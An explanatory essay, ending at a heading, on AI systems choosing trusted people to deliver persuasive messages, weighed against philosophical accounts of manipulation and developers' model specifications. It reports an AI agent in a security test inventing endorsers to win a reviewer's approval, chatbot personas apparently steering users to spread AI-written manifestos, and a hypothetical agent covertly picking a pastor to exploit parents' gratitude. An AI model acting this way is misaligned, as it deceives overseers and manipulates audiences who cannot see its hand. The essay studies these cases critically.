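# AI systems that choose trusted people to deliver persuasive messages

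## An AI, a messenger and an audience

Messenger selection is the choice of who will deliver a message. A health department does it when it sends a nurse rather than an official to speak at a school, and a shoe company does it when it pays a runner to wear its shoes. AI systems have started to do it as well. A system can suggest a speaker to the people it works for, hire one, persuade someone to speak, or invent a speaker, and listeners may hear the message from someone they have trusted for years.

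Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Under any definition, whether this is manipulation or fair persuasion also depends on what each party did. The sender is the AI system, together with whoever set its goal. The messenger is the person who delivers the message. The audience is the people whose beliefs or actions the sender is trying to change.

We treat the AI and the people behind it as one sender because naming only one of them would leave something out. An AI agent (a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending email or making payments) has no legal identity, as a lawyer points out in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). When an agent hires someone, the contract has to belong to the developer, the company that owns the account or the platform. Nobody would answer for the message if we named only the agent. But we can't name only the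 people either, because an agent with a broad goal can write an instruction its owner never saw and could not have predicted. We will still have to separate the two when dividing up blame, but a listener who wonders "who is really talking to me?" is hearing from both.

Messengers differ in how much they know about their role. An informed messenger knows whose message it is, why the sender chose them, and that they may refuse or change it. An unwitting messenger does not know that an AI chose them or shaped what they say. Many real messengers fall between the two, as the cases below show.

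### Advising people on whom to ask

In the mildest arrangement, the AI helps people decide whom to approach, and people handle the rest. Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, which won in November 2025, ran a program for online creators with large social media followings who might speak up for him. In the final weeks, it used an Instagram chatbot called Manychat to help recruit them. Gabriella Zutrau, the consultant who piloted the bot, explained in Campaigns & Elections' *How a Chatbot Helped Mamdani’s Campaign Court Influencers* that users who interacted with Mamdani's posts got an automatic reply. If they had fewer than 20,000 followers, the bot sent a link or collected an email address. If they had more (the largest accounts had up to 35 million), it sent a form and asked them to continue outside Instagram, where campaign staff could organize them.

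This is AI only in a loose sense, since a person wrote the rule and the software just compared one number with a threshold. It did not predict what a creator would say, and Zutrau admitted that people who wrote in to express disdain got the form anyway.

Still, this is messenger selection in its simplest form. The rule sorted possible speakers by reach, without considering expertise or honesty. The creators knew which campaign was asking and could ignore the form. If someone replaced the threshold with a model that reads every follower's posts and predicts who would move which voters, the arrangement would be the same, but an outsider would find it much harder to reconstruct the reasons for any particular choice. Researchers have already moved partway toward this, in a trial where an algorithm chose the peer leaders.

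### Hiring a carrier

RentAHuman, a website that launched in February 2026, lets AI agents pay people to do physical tasks. People list their skills and location, and an agent searches the profiles through a software interface and pays the person it hires once the work is done. Most of the jobs have nothing to do with persuasion. Semafor, citing WIRED, put the number of job ads at more than 11,000 that month, including one for counting pigeons in Washington. An agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

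In one early ad that did involve a message, an agent called Symbient offered $100 to anyone who would stand in a crowded spot with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign", according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The ad is unusual because the message is its own disclosure. (Disclosure here means telling the messenger or the audience who is behind a message and how the sender chose the messenger.) The person holding the sign and anyone who reads it know who is paying. They don't know why this person got the job, though presumably it was because they were nearby and said yes. If the sign instead carried a slogan for a candidate or a pill, the job and the fee would be the same, but passers-by would no longer know that an AI had paid for it.

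By March 2026, the sign job had become the site's usual gig, according to Wilkins in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*, with one man holding his sign at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo. As of December 2026, RentAHuman's front page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertises sign campaigns on busy corners and more than 787,000 profiles. Customers can pick someone nearby themselves or "let your AI agent make the match".

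The most detailed account of how much of the choosing agents do themselves concerns Lobsty Klawfman, an agent that hired a man in Mexico to release a lobster into the sea and film it. Its anonymous operators told Wilkins that the agent had picked him from about 70 candidates after emailing quite a few of them. He was a content creator and self-described PR expert, which made him a sensible choice for a stunt meant to be seen online. But the operators also said that they had stepped in a few times to make sure the lobster would be well looked after, and that they had to describe the man's photos and videos to the agent because it could not see them. All of this comes from people promoting a stunt, which is a reason for some doubt.

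Wider counts don't establish how many of the employers are AIs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 RentAHuman listings from February and found that about a third had come in through software channels rather than the website, but people can use those channels too. Like the researchers, the workers had no reliable way to tell whether a person or an AI was hiring them. In a snapshot from the end of May, YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, counted 779 listings that asked for actual work. Of these, 676 labeled the requester as human and 71 as an agent or bot. Those labels come from the users or the platform, and they cannot show who designed a task. It is safe to say that some agents hire people, and that people do much of the hiring on a site built for agents.

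YeckehZaare also recorded what the listings asked workers to do or hand over. Of the 779 listings, 123 required the worker to produce a public post, and 190 required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an outside account. (The coding did not separate posts that were the job itself from posts that only proved the job was done.) These two figures may matter more here than all the sign-holding jobs, because a worker who posts from a personal account is speaking to friends, while someone holding a sign on a street corner is a stranger to nearly everyone who walks past. A worker who cannot tell that the employer is an AI may be an unwitting messenger to those friends.

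### Persuading its own user

A chatbot can use the person it is already talking to as a messenger, so it doesn't need a marketplace to find one. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) examined hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and described a pattern that took off around the start of April 2025, in which users reported that they had "awakened" their AI. The vast majority of cases began with OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o. These users had met a persona, a character that a chatbot adopts and maintains through a conversation. The personas closely resembled one another, with the same talk of spirals, recursion and consciousness, and Lopez called them spiral personas.

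Then the users began to speak for them. A typical user came back to a Reddit account, sometimes one that had lain dormant for a long time, and posted an introduction on the persona's behalf: a few lines of their own, then a long manifesto that the AI had written. Projects followed. Users passed around "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out the same sort of persona in other people's chatbots. They founded forums and websites, and some campaigned for AI rights. In time a number of accounts carried almost nothing but AI-written text. Lopez's reading is that the personas were "convincing their users to do things which promote certain interests", and that many of these users were not the sort of people who would have taken up such a project unprompted. If that is right, the user is the messenger and the other people on the forum are the audience. (The audience was mostly unmoved. Ordinary forums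 shut the posts down quickly, which is often why the users founded their own.)

An obvious objection is that the users may be the real authors. Much of the support for this comes from Lopez's own material. In the few transcripts found, the user had often started by pasting in a seed, which amounts to asking for such a persona. Some personas were hostile to the spiral talk, apparently mirroring users who disliked it. The campaigning for AI rights usually fitted the user's existing beliefs. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a reply on a personal blog, takes the middle view that user and persona were "co-producing a narrative that flatters both". The blogger also thinks Lopez overstates the persona's agency and understates the role of the underlying model, whose training makes some characters easy to bring out and others hard.

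The timing counts against the idea that it was all the users' doing. Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, then a few, then a surge within days of a ChatGPT update on March 27, and people's taste for mysticism did not change that week. But seeds spread from user to user, which also produces sudden surges. The sample also includes only people who posted, so it misses users who ignored a chatbot that urged them to spread the word. The evidence seems to me to support little more than shared authorship between users and chatbots.

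Each persona had only one possible messenger, the user at the keyboard, so nobody selected these users. The case shows a persuaded human passing on an AI's words without the AI having chosen among people.

### Inventing an endorser

An invented endorser is a fictitious person whom the sender presents as an independent supporter of the message. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, describes a case in its *Incident Report* (2026). During a security test at AISI in July 2026, an AI agent invented people to win approval from a real reviewer, who refused.

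A sender who invents the messenger doesn't have to find someone both trusted and willing. A creator can ignore the form, a worker on RentAHuman can skip the ad, and a chatbot's user can close the window. An invented endorser can't refuse, has no reputation to lose, and won't later retract the endorsement.

### Why use a human voice at all

An AI system's objective is the quantity that someone has instructed or trained it to maximize. Saying that the system "wants" a human messenger means only that this quantity may be higher when a person delivers the message. Why would a human messenger help if AI is already good at persuasion?

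AI is good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes without being told whether it was a human or an AI, and then rated the proposal again. The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than randomly recruited online workers did, 5.6 points further than the top performers from a persuasion tournament, 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, four of whom were world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence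 compared with a neutral chat, while talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A messenger who reads out an AI's script does so at human speed, so the sender loses this advantage and needs the messenger to supply another.

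All the persuaders in these experiments were strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much persuasion by text happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, where it can be unusually effective, and that the AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom people already know and trust. They did not test this, but an AI that chose a nurse or a pastor to deliver its message would be betting on it.

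A messenger can also get the message in front of people. Account checks and verification keep AI systems out of some channels, and it is hard to get 14 minutes of someone's attention without paying them to take a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues add that, for mass persuasion, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is per viewing. A pastor speaks to a congregation every Sunday. The pastor can also repeat the message the next week, which may matter a good deal because the effect of one conversation fades. When the researchers went back to participants in the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

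According to Hackenburg and colleagues, studies have not found that labeling a message as AI-generated makes it less persuasive. The evidence is therefore weak so far for another possible motive for using a human messenger, which is to keep people from discounting what they know a machine wrote. But those studies concern labels on text, and people may feel differently about learning that software chose their pastor to deliver a message.

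### The clinic case

In an invented example, a county health department asks an AI agent to raise measles-vaccine bookings among 3,000 parents. The agent predicts that 10% of them will book after a plain letter, 18% if a clinic nurse speaks to them, and 26% if a local pastor does. It picks the pastor and writes the script. Nobody tells the parents that an AI chose the speaker and wrote the words, or why it chose the pastor.

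The agent and the health department together are the sender, the pastor is the messenger, and the parents are the audience. The agent's objective is the number of bookings. Acceptance is the share of the audience that believes a message or acts as requested, which here is the share of parents who book. The three percentages are the agent's predictions, and nobody has checked them against what parents do.

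The example uses a vaccine because most people who think about the case will want the children vaccinated, so if something still bothers them, it is probably the method and not the cause. The case leaves open whether the pastor knows everything about the agent or nothing, and whether the pastor believes the script. The parents might listen because they think the pastor has looked into measles, or because the pastor sat with their mother when she was dying. The agent might have put the pastor's name in a memo to county staff, offered the church a fee, or written to the pastor and argued for vaccination itself, and the parents would hear the same words on Sunday each time.

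## What makes influence manipulative

Influence can be manipulative even when the message is true. Every sentence of the pastor's script in the clinic case may be true. Measles is dangerous, the vaccine works, and the clinic has appointments on Saturday. But a parent who learned how the county had picked the pastor might still be angry, and being told that the facts about measles were correct would not change that.

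Manipulation here means wrongful influence that works neither by force nor by openly offered reasons. This definition doesn't specify what makes the influence wrong. Some philosophers would not define manipulation as wrong at all. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, separates the question of which influences are manipulative from the question of when manipulation is wrong. In one of its cases, an FBI interrogator wants a captured terrorist to reveal where a bomb is, and manipulating the terrorist may well be the right thing to do. Anyone who prefers that usage can read "manipulative" below as "in need of a justification".

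Most of this literature is about one party acting directly on another. A messenger adds a third person, who may be helping the sender or may also be under the sender's influence, so the theories need to be extended somewhat to cover this case.

### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, by targeting and exploiting weak points in how they decide. Its covertness separates it from persuasion, which offers reasons, and coercion, which uses threats, because people can recognize and respond to both of those. Everyone has some weak points, such as a tendency to stick with the default option. Others come from a person's circumstances (people short of money will take a bad loan) or from individual history and habits. The paper raises concerns about online platforms because they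 collect the data that reveal a person's weak points and also control what that person sees next.

In the clinic case, parents can see the pastor and can tell that someone wants them to book, but they can't see that software compared three speakers and chose the pastor for the highest predicted bookings. The influence is therefore partly hidden, and whether it is manipulative depends on whether the agent also exploited a weak point. Trust is not in itself a weak point. Almost nobody has personally tested a vaccine, and a parent who takes a competent nurse's word for it is deciding well. But a parent who books out of gratitude for what the pastor did at a deathbed is deciding for reasons unrelated to measles. An agent that detected and used this gratitude would closely fit the definition of manipulation.

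Now suppose the pastor hides nothing. The pastor tells the congregation that the county's software looked for the speaker they would find hardest to refuse, and then says to one father, "After everything I did for your family, you owe me this." The father knows who is behind the request, why the pastor is the one making it and what sort of appeal it is, but most people would still call this guilt trip manipulative. Susser and colleagues could answer that something stays hidden, because the father doesn't notice how strongly guilt is acting on him. But people rarely know exactly why an argument moved them, so by that standard nearly all influence is hidden. It seems better to say that manipulation is usually hidden but doesn't have to be. If so, fully disclosing how the sender chose the messenger will remove many objections, but it can't guarantee that the influence is fair.

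### Trickery

The encyclopedia entry opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans but has run out of reasons to give her. He could charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, do her a small favor so that she feels obliged, or draw her attention to some detail that frightens her. According to Noggle's own theory, the trickery account, tactics like these are manipulative because Irving is trying to put Tonya into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters.

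An earlier article by Noggle, *Manipulative Actions* (1996), explains what "faulty" means. Beliefs ought to fit the evidence, desires ought to fit the person's reasons, and emotions ought to fit what is at stake. A manipulator moves them away from where they ought to be. Frightening people is therefore fine when there is something to fear. For example, a parent who hears of measles at their child's school should be alarmed. The standard is the influencer's own view of what is fitting, so someone who sincerely but wrongly believes vaccines are dangerous, and frightens parents about them, is doing harm but isn't manipulating them.

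A true script can still trick the parents in this sense. They may falsely believe that the pastor alone decided to raise the subject, even though that claim isn't in the script. They may also mistake their gratitude for confidence in the vaccine. But they may instead correctly believe that the pastor is careful and has read up on measles, and not mind who first suggested the talk. In that case, none of their important beliefs or feelings is faulty, so they have no grounds for complaint under Noggle's account, even if they never hear about the AI.

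Pressure is hard to fit into this picture. If the pastor phones a mother every evening until she books, she may give in because she wants the calls to stop, without having any false beliefs or misplaced fears. In *Pressure, Trickery, and a Unified Account of Manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that people under pressure make a mistake too, because they act against their own judgment of what is best, much as people do when they yield to temptation. That covers a mother who gives in and regrets it, but not one who correctly works out that booking is better for her than another week of phone calls.

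Pressure is a particular concern when the sender picks the messenger, because a person can apply more of it than a letter can. It is uncomfortable to refuse someone you will see every Sunday. When the agent predicts 26% for the pastor and 10% for the letter, some of the difference may come from parents who would agree to avoid that discomfort.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk (2022) argues in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In Klenk's account, a manipulator wants someone to do, believe or feel something, and chooses a method of bringing it about without caring whether the method will show that person what reasons there are for it. The manipulator needn't want anyone to reason badly.

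On this account, choosing a messenger purely for acceptance looks worse than it does on any of the others. The agent compared 10%, 18% and 26% and took the largest. It would have sent an astrologer if one had scored 27%. A speaker's ability to explain measles mattered only to the extent that it raised the percentage. If these parents tend to book once they understand the disease, that ability might have raised it a good deal, and an agent trying to maximize bookings would have sent informative speakers, but only by luck.

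The pastor's sincerity doesn't change this verdict, because the sender is the careless party. If the pastor spent an hour on each family's questions and cared very much that they understood, Klenk's account would imply that the pastor persuaded the parents fairly while the county and its agent manipulated them through the pastor. Both can be true, just as someone can drive recklessly and hurt nobody.

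The account counts too much ordinary behavior as manipulation. A man who puts on a clean shirt before asking his neighbor for a ladder hopes the shirt will help, though he doesn't think it gives the neighbor any reason to lend the ladder. Surely he has done nothing wrong. Klenk could accept that wearing the shirt is trivial manipulation, but a more useful reply would be to ask whether the shirt replaces reasons or only accompanies them. Every campaign needs someone to give the talk, and if three speakers all know the subject, it is hard to see what is wrong with choosing the one people enjoy listening to.

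### Four marks proposed for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) wanted a definition of manipulation that people could apply to software. They found that earlier definitions drew on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness, and harm in the ordinary sense. A system has an incentive if changing people raises the quantity it is trained to increase. It has intent if it behaves as though it had worked out how changing people would raise that quantity. Covertness is the extent to which people are unaware of the specific ways the system is trying to change them.

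The clinic agent clearly shows the first three features. Among 3,000 parents, it expects 780 bookings if it sends the pastor and 540 if it sends the nurse, so it has an incentive to send the pastor and gain 240 more bookings. It compared how parents would respond to each speaker, which looks like planning. Nobody told the parents how the speaker was chosen. Harm is less clear because more children would get the vaccine, although families who found out later might stop trusting the pastor or the clinic.

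In the definition they finally propose, Carroll and colleagues leave harm out. A system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. The clinic agent meets that description no matter how many children it protects. (The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans manipulative systems only where they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to.)

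A reading program can also have an incentive to change a child, act as if it had a plan, and not explain the plan. For example, it might track which words the child keeps missing and work them into the next day's story, so that the child learns them without realizing it. Hardly anyone would object, partly because the family signed up for a program that teaches reading and knows roughly how such programs work, even if the child doesn't notice each step. In the pastor's case, parents know that churches sometimes host talks on public health, but they don't know that software now ranks clergy by expected yield, and nobody has asked them whether they accept it.

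### What people would choose under better conditions

Tarsney (2025), in *Deception and manipulation in generative AI*, defines deception and manipulation by their effect on people, regardless of the system's purpose. A statement from an AI is deceptive if it leads people away from the beliefs they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions, which roughly means having the relevant information and enough time to think about it. It is manipulative if it leads them away from the choices they would endorse under those conditions. Tarsney intends this to be stricter than the standard people usually apply to one another, because it also covers output that misleads unintentionally.

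Tarsney wrote about statements, and choosing a speaker isn't one, so the test has to cover the script and the choice of speaker together. If most of the 780 parents would also book after reading everything about measles and thinking it over for a week, the pastor moved them toward the choice they would endorse, and nobody manipulated them. The agent expects the plain letter to leave 2,700 parents without a booking, so the letter may well lead more parents than the talk does to a choice they wouldn't endorse. Parents might still be deceived if they come away falsely believing that the talk was the pastor's own idea.

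Tarsney's test overlooks ugly methods that lead to the right choice. Suppose the pastor tells a hesitant parent, "Your mother would have been ashamed of you," which may be true. The parent books, and would have endorsed booking after a week's reflection. By Tarsney's test the pastor did not manipulate the parent, yet using someone's dead mother to get a signature is close to a textbook example of manipulation. Tarsney could reply that the test is a standard for AI output, where motives are hard to establish and errors reach millions of people, and doesn't need to match every use of the word. That is fair, but somebody judging the clinic case will want to know how the parents reached their choice as well as whether it was a good one.

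### Whether trust would survive an explanation

*Trust and Antitrust* (Baier, 1986) asks when trust is morally healthy, a slightly different question from what manipulation is. Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. Kant's neighbors could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, not betrayed. Trusting someone means relying on their good will, and so letting them get close enough to do harm.

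Baier then tests whether a relationship of trust is sound by asking whether it could continue if each side knew what the other was relying on. It fails the test if either side depends on something in the other that would weaken once the other knew it was being relied on, such as timidity or ignorance of an affair.

The sender in the clinic case uses the trust between pastor and parents without being a party to it. The test can be extended to this case by asking whether the parents would still trust the pastor about vaccines if they knew what the sender was relying on. If the pastor told them, "The county sent me because people here already ask me about vaccines, and I took the trouble to learn," it would do no damage and might even help. Saying "The county sent me because I buried your relatives and you find it hard to refuse me" would probably end the conversation.

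Baier saw that the test itself can destroy healthy trust, and compared trust to a delicate plant that may die from having its roots inspected. Some parents, for example, would recoil at the mention of an AI, whatever it had done. A worse problem is that unshakable trust always passes, so the test works best on people who are still able to leave. Members of a cult might learn that their leader was relying on their loneliness and carry on as before.

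### Where the accounts part over the clinic case

Sunday's talk could stay the same except that the pastor opens by telling parents that the county's AI chose the speaker and wrote the talk, and why. Susser and colleagues and Carroll and colleagues would then no longer see manipulation, because the influence would not be covert. Klenk still would, because the AI chose just as carelessly as before. For Noggle, it would depend on whether gratitude is still what persuades the parents after the announcement.

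If the county had instead told the agent to find whoever could best answer parents' questions, and the pastor turned out to be a retired pediatric nurse, Klenk's objection would no longer apply, and neither would most of Noggle's. The parents would still know nothing about the AI, so anyone who thinks covertness is the main thing that makes influence manipulative would still have grounds to object, though weaker ones, because the agent would no longer be exploiting a vulnerability.

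If the campaign sold a useless vitamin instead of the vaccine, using a script of carefully selected true statements, Tarsney would judge it differently, because well-informed parents would not buy the vitamin. Klenk would judge the two campaigns alike, as long as the agent picked the pastor in the same way. This is probably the deepest disagreement among the accounts, since some are about the method of influence and Tarsney's is about the outcome.

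The reason to judge influence by its method is that people who disagree about the goal can all apply that test. If the only question were whether the message is good for people, each sender would answer it in its own favor. A vitamin seller also believes in the product, or can claim to, and an AI system told to raise bookings is badly placed to judge. Still, people who want children vaccinated have reason to favor judging by the goal, since a county that refuses to send the pastor gives up 240 expected bookings.

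Each of these accounts also applies to how the agent got the pastor to speak. If the agent wrote to the pastor under a county employee's name, or picked its arguments by predicting which would work on an overworked minister, then the pastor was the first person it manipulated. This affects the parents as well. Trusted people are worth listening to partly because they refuse to pass some things on. An informed messenger who dislikes the script can change it or decline to deliver it. An unwitting messenger can still turn down a script that looks false, but has no reason to ask what the sender is after, so the parents lose a safeguard they think they have.

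### Whether an AI needs intentions

Ordinary speech suggests that manipulation has to be intentional. Susser and colleagues include intention in their definition. Noggle's manipulator is trying to move someone away from what the manipulator regards as fitting, and Klenk's manipulator is careless about reasons but still has an aim. If AI systems have no aims of their own, then on these views the clinic agent manipulated nobody, and only people could be manipulators.

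If manipulation requires intent, no one manipulated the parents. The county asked for bookings and never mentioned pastors or deathbeds. The agent picked the pastor, but by assumption it intended nothing. Yet the parents got exactly the treatment that would have counted as manipulation if a county official had planned it. On this view, a county could avoid the charge of manipulation by having software do the planning.

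The opposite view is that manipulation doesn't require intentions in any rich sense. Tarsney leaves intentions out altogether and looks at the effect. Carroll and colleagues ask only whether the system acts as if it had them. An agent that predicts how parents will react to three speakers and picks the one who scores best has whatever part of an intention matters to the parents. The AISI test agent that invented supporters to influence the reviewer is an even clearer case, because it is hard to describe what it did without mentioning what it was trying to achieve.

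The clinic agent's choice of person depended on its predictions about the parents, and it would have picked someone else if those predictions had been different. An outsider can look for that dependence without settling whether software has a mind. Looking for it also answers the objection that it is too easy to say a system acted "as if" it wanted something. One could say that the Mamdani campaign's chatbot acted as if it wanted influential friends, but it chose creators by follower count alone and would have done so whatever their effect on voters.

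To judge a case, then, it seems enough to ask whether the sender, taken as a whole, chose this messenger because of the predicted effect on the audience. Intentions matter again when someone has to divide the blame. A county official who knew about the deathbeds and approved the plan is more to blame than one who only typed in a target.

### What developers ask of their models

AI companies also have to decide what counts as manipulation, because they train models to avoid it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants from its Claude models. In late November, Anthropic still called it "the final authority on our vision for Claude" on the document's web page.

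Askell and colleagues define manipulation as trying to influence people's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations, make well-reasoned arguments, and appeal to emotions or self-interest when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not bribe people into believing things or exploit their psychological weaknesses or biases. The ban on exploiting weaknesses resembles Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation, and the condition that emotional appeals be accurate and relevant would fit Noggle's.

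"Bypass" doesn't fit the clinic case well, though, because a parent who thinks "the pastor is wise, the pastor says to book, so I'll book" is reasoning, and perhaps reasoning well. Whether the parent was manipulated then depends almost entirely on whether sending the pastor was a legitimate means of influence. Sending a pastor who knows about measles looks like a way of sharing evidence, but sending one who is merely beloved doesn't seem to match anything on the permitted list.

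The rules on honesty leave a larger gap because, according to Askell and colleagues, they "solely pertain to Claude's own assertions". Claude's rules on avoiding harm determine whether it may help someone else deceive or manipulate. This division is sensible, since Claude would otherwise be lying whenever it wrote a debate speech or a dishonest character in a novel. The constitution calls such writing performative, meaning that both sides know it doesn't express Claude's own view.

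When an AI persuades through a messenger, the audience doesn't know that the AI wrote the message. Suppose Claude writes a line for the pastor: "I have thought about this for a long time, and I felt I had to speak." The county knows that Claude drafted it and treats it as a draft, but the parents hear a sincere statement from someone they trust. Claude could not honestly say that sentence to the parents itself. Yet when the pastor says it, it breaks no rule about Claude's assertions, even if the pastor only recently started thinking about measles.

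Other parts of the text narrow the gap. Claude should basically never deceive anyone it is interacting with, and the ban on creating false impressions covers actions, selective emphasis and technically true statements as well as lies. So if Claude writes to the pastor, it can't mislead the pastor about whose message this is. But the ban refers to impressions in the user's mind. Read literally, the honesty rules protect the parents less than the pastor, because the parents are not users and never interact with Claude.

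Only the rules on harm are left to cover the parents. Askell and colleagues generally treat harm that Claude does directly as worse than harm that comes about through someone else's free choice. They compare a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a class that a burglar happens to attend. But the burglar knows he is breaking into a house, while an unwitting pastor doesn't know what the talk is part of, so it is doubtful that the pastor's "free choice" reduces the agent's responsibility by much. They also hold Claude to a higher standard for things it does unprompted than for things people tell it to do, and although the county asked for bookings, the agent chose the pastor on its own initiative.

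The part of the constitution that applies most directly to the parents is a rule of thumb: if Claude is trying to influence people in ways it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or expects they would be upset to find out, that is a red flag for manipulation. The rule covers anyone Claude is trying to influence, even when someone else delivers the message. It is nearly the same as Baier's test and has the same weakness with people whom nothing would upset. It would probably flag the clinic case, at least if the agent had to explain the deathbeds. According to a related passage, people's trust in a source should respond to how reliable the source is. That passage is about trust in AI systems, and mentions doctors and encyclopedias, but the idea easily extends to a pastor speaking about vaccines.

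OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, announced a version based on five values: the model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm low, be honest and open, support people's agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model does as well as what it knows, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". Care includes following relevant social and professional norms. For example, a hospital chaplain's professional norms might forbid using bedside visits to promote anything.

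The previous version (OpenAI, 2025) set out red-line principles for every deployment of OpenAI's models. One commits OpenAI not to let the models "be used for targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", or for undermining human autonomy. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the update left the red lines unchanged. Because this principle concerns what people use a model for, it covers parents who never interact with the model, whereas Claude's honesty rules do not. But the principle doesn't define manipulation, so whoever applies it still has to choose among the accounts above. Depending on that choice, an agent that works through 3,000 parents to find the most persuasive speaker for them is carrying out either targeted manipulation or a good outreach plan.

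Mowshowitz also reports a new note that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This helps only when the model is forbidden to say something and finds a person to say it instead. It doesn't cover the clinic case, where nothing stopped the agent from writing to parents itself. The agent sent the pastor because the pastor would be more effective. The same comparison of versions shows that the rule about controlling and communicating side effects has been loosened, so that a user can now override it. Damage to a pastor's standing in the congregation is one such side effect.

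Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always behave as theirs describes.

### The facts that matter

Someone judging a real case can do so without deciding which of these theories is right. It is more useful to identify the factors that determine whether influence is manipulative under each theory, and there are fewer factors than theories.

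The sender's objective comes first, because Klenk's charge of indifference and the incentive described by Carroll and colleagues both depend on it. If a system's only objective is bookings, whatever the parents come to understand is a by-product. A system whose objective also gives weight to what parents know after the talk would probably choose a different messenger, and the verdict on whether its influence is manipulative would probably differ too.

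A congregation might trust its pastor because the pastor has studied measles or because the pastor sat at a sick member's bedside, but only the first is a reason to believe what the pastor says about measles. Noggle's unfitting emotions, the weak points that Susser and colleagues describe, and Anthropic's condition that appeals be relevant all raise the question of whether the audience's reason for trusting a person is also a reason to believe that person's claim.

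What the pastor knew determines whether the pastor was the sender's colleague or its first target, and whether anyone could have stopped a bad message before it reached the parents. Whether the influence was covert depends on what the parents knew. One can also apply Baier's test by explaining the arrangement to some of the parents and seeing whether they still want to hear from the pastor.

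## What the AI was told to maximize

The clinic agent chose the pastor because the county told it to raise bookings. With a different objective, it might have chosen the nurse, or a parent nobody at the health department had heard of. For more than twenty years, researchers have worked on software that chooses messengers, and much of that work aims only to get a message to as many people as possible. This problem is usually called influence maximization, which is a little misleading because the public-health version counts everyone who hears a message, whether or not they believe it.

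### How an algorithm picks people

The software starts from a network, which is a list of people and of who talks to whom. *Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention in youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) uses the most common model of how a message spreads through a network. Each person who hears the message gets one try at passing it to each contact, and each try succeeds with probability *p*. If the sender first briefs a set of people *S*, then *f(S)* is the average number of people who will have heard the message by the time it stops spreading. The task is to find the set of at most *k* people that makes *f(S)* largest.

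Suppose a school has ten parents and the sender can brief two of them. Ana talks to Ben and three other parents. Ben talks to Ana and two others. Cal talks to the remaining two. There are no other ties, and *p* is one half.

If the sender briefs only Ana, she counts as 1. Her four contacts each have an even chance of hearing the message, which adds 2. Ben's two other contacts hear it only if Ana tells Ben and Ben tells them, so each has a one-in-four chance, which adds 0.5. Ana's expected reach is therefore 3.5. The same calculation gives 3.25 for Ben and 2 for Cal, and nobody has a higher expected reach than Ana.

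A greedy algorithm picks Ana first, then adds the person who most increases the expected reach. Ben now adds only 1 parent, because he and his friends might well have heard from Ana anyway, while Cal adds 2. The algorithm therefore picks Cal, for an expected reach of 5.5 parents. Training the two most popular parents, Ana and Ben, would give an expected reach of 4.5. Ana and Cal reach more parents for any *p* above 0, since their expected reach is 2 + 6*p* + 2*p*², compared with 2 + 5*p* for Ana and Ben.

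With ten parents, one could check all 45 pairs, but there are about 250 quadrillion ways to choose 15 people out of 100, so larger problems need a shortcut such as the greedy method. Because each extra messenger adds less as the group grows, as Ben did once Ana was chosen, this method always achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the best possible reach.

This calculation ignores whether anyone believes Cal. Reach is the number of people who hear the message, whether or not they accept it. Informed acceptance is the share who both act on the message and understand it, for instance well enough to state its main benefit and main risk. The same greedy method can maximize reach, acceptance or informed acceptance, but may pick different people for each. If half of the parents in Ana's circle would act on what they heard, but only a fifth of those in Cal's would, then Ben adds 0.5 expected acceptances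 and Cal adds 0.4, so the algorithm picks Ben instead of Cal.

The data the sender needs also depend on its goal. Maximizing reach requires data on who talks to whom, while maximizing acceptance requires predicting who yields to whom. Most of the objections to the clinic agent are about that prediction.

### The CHANGE trial

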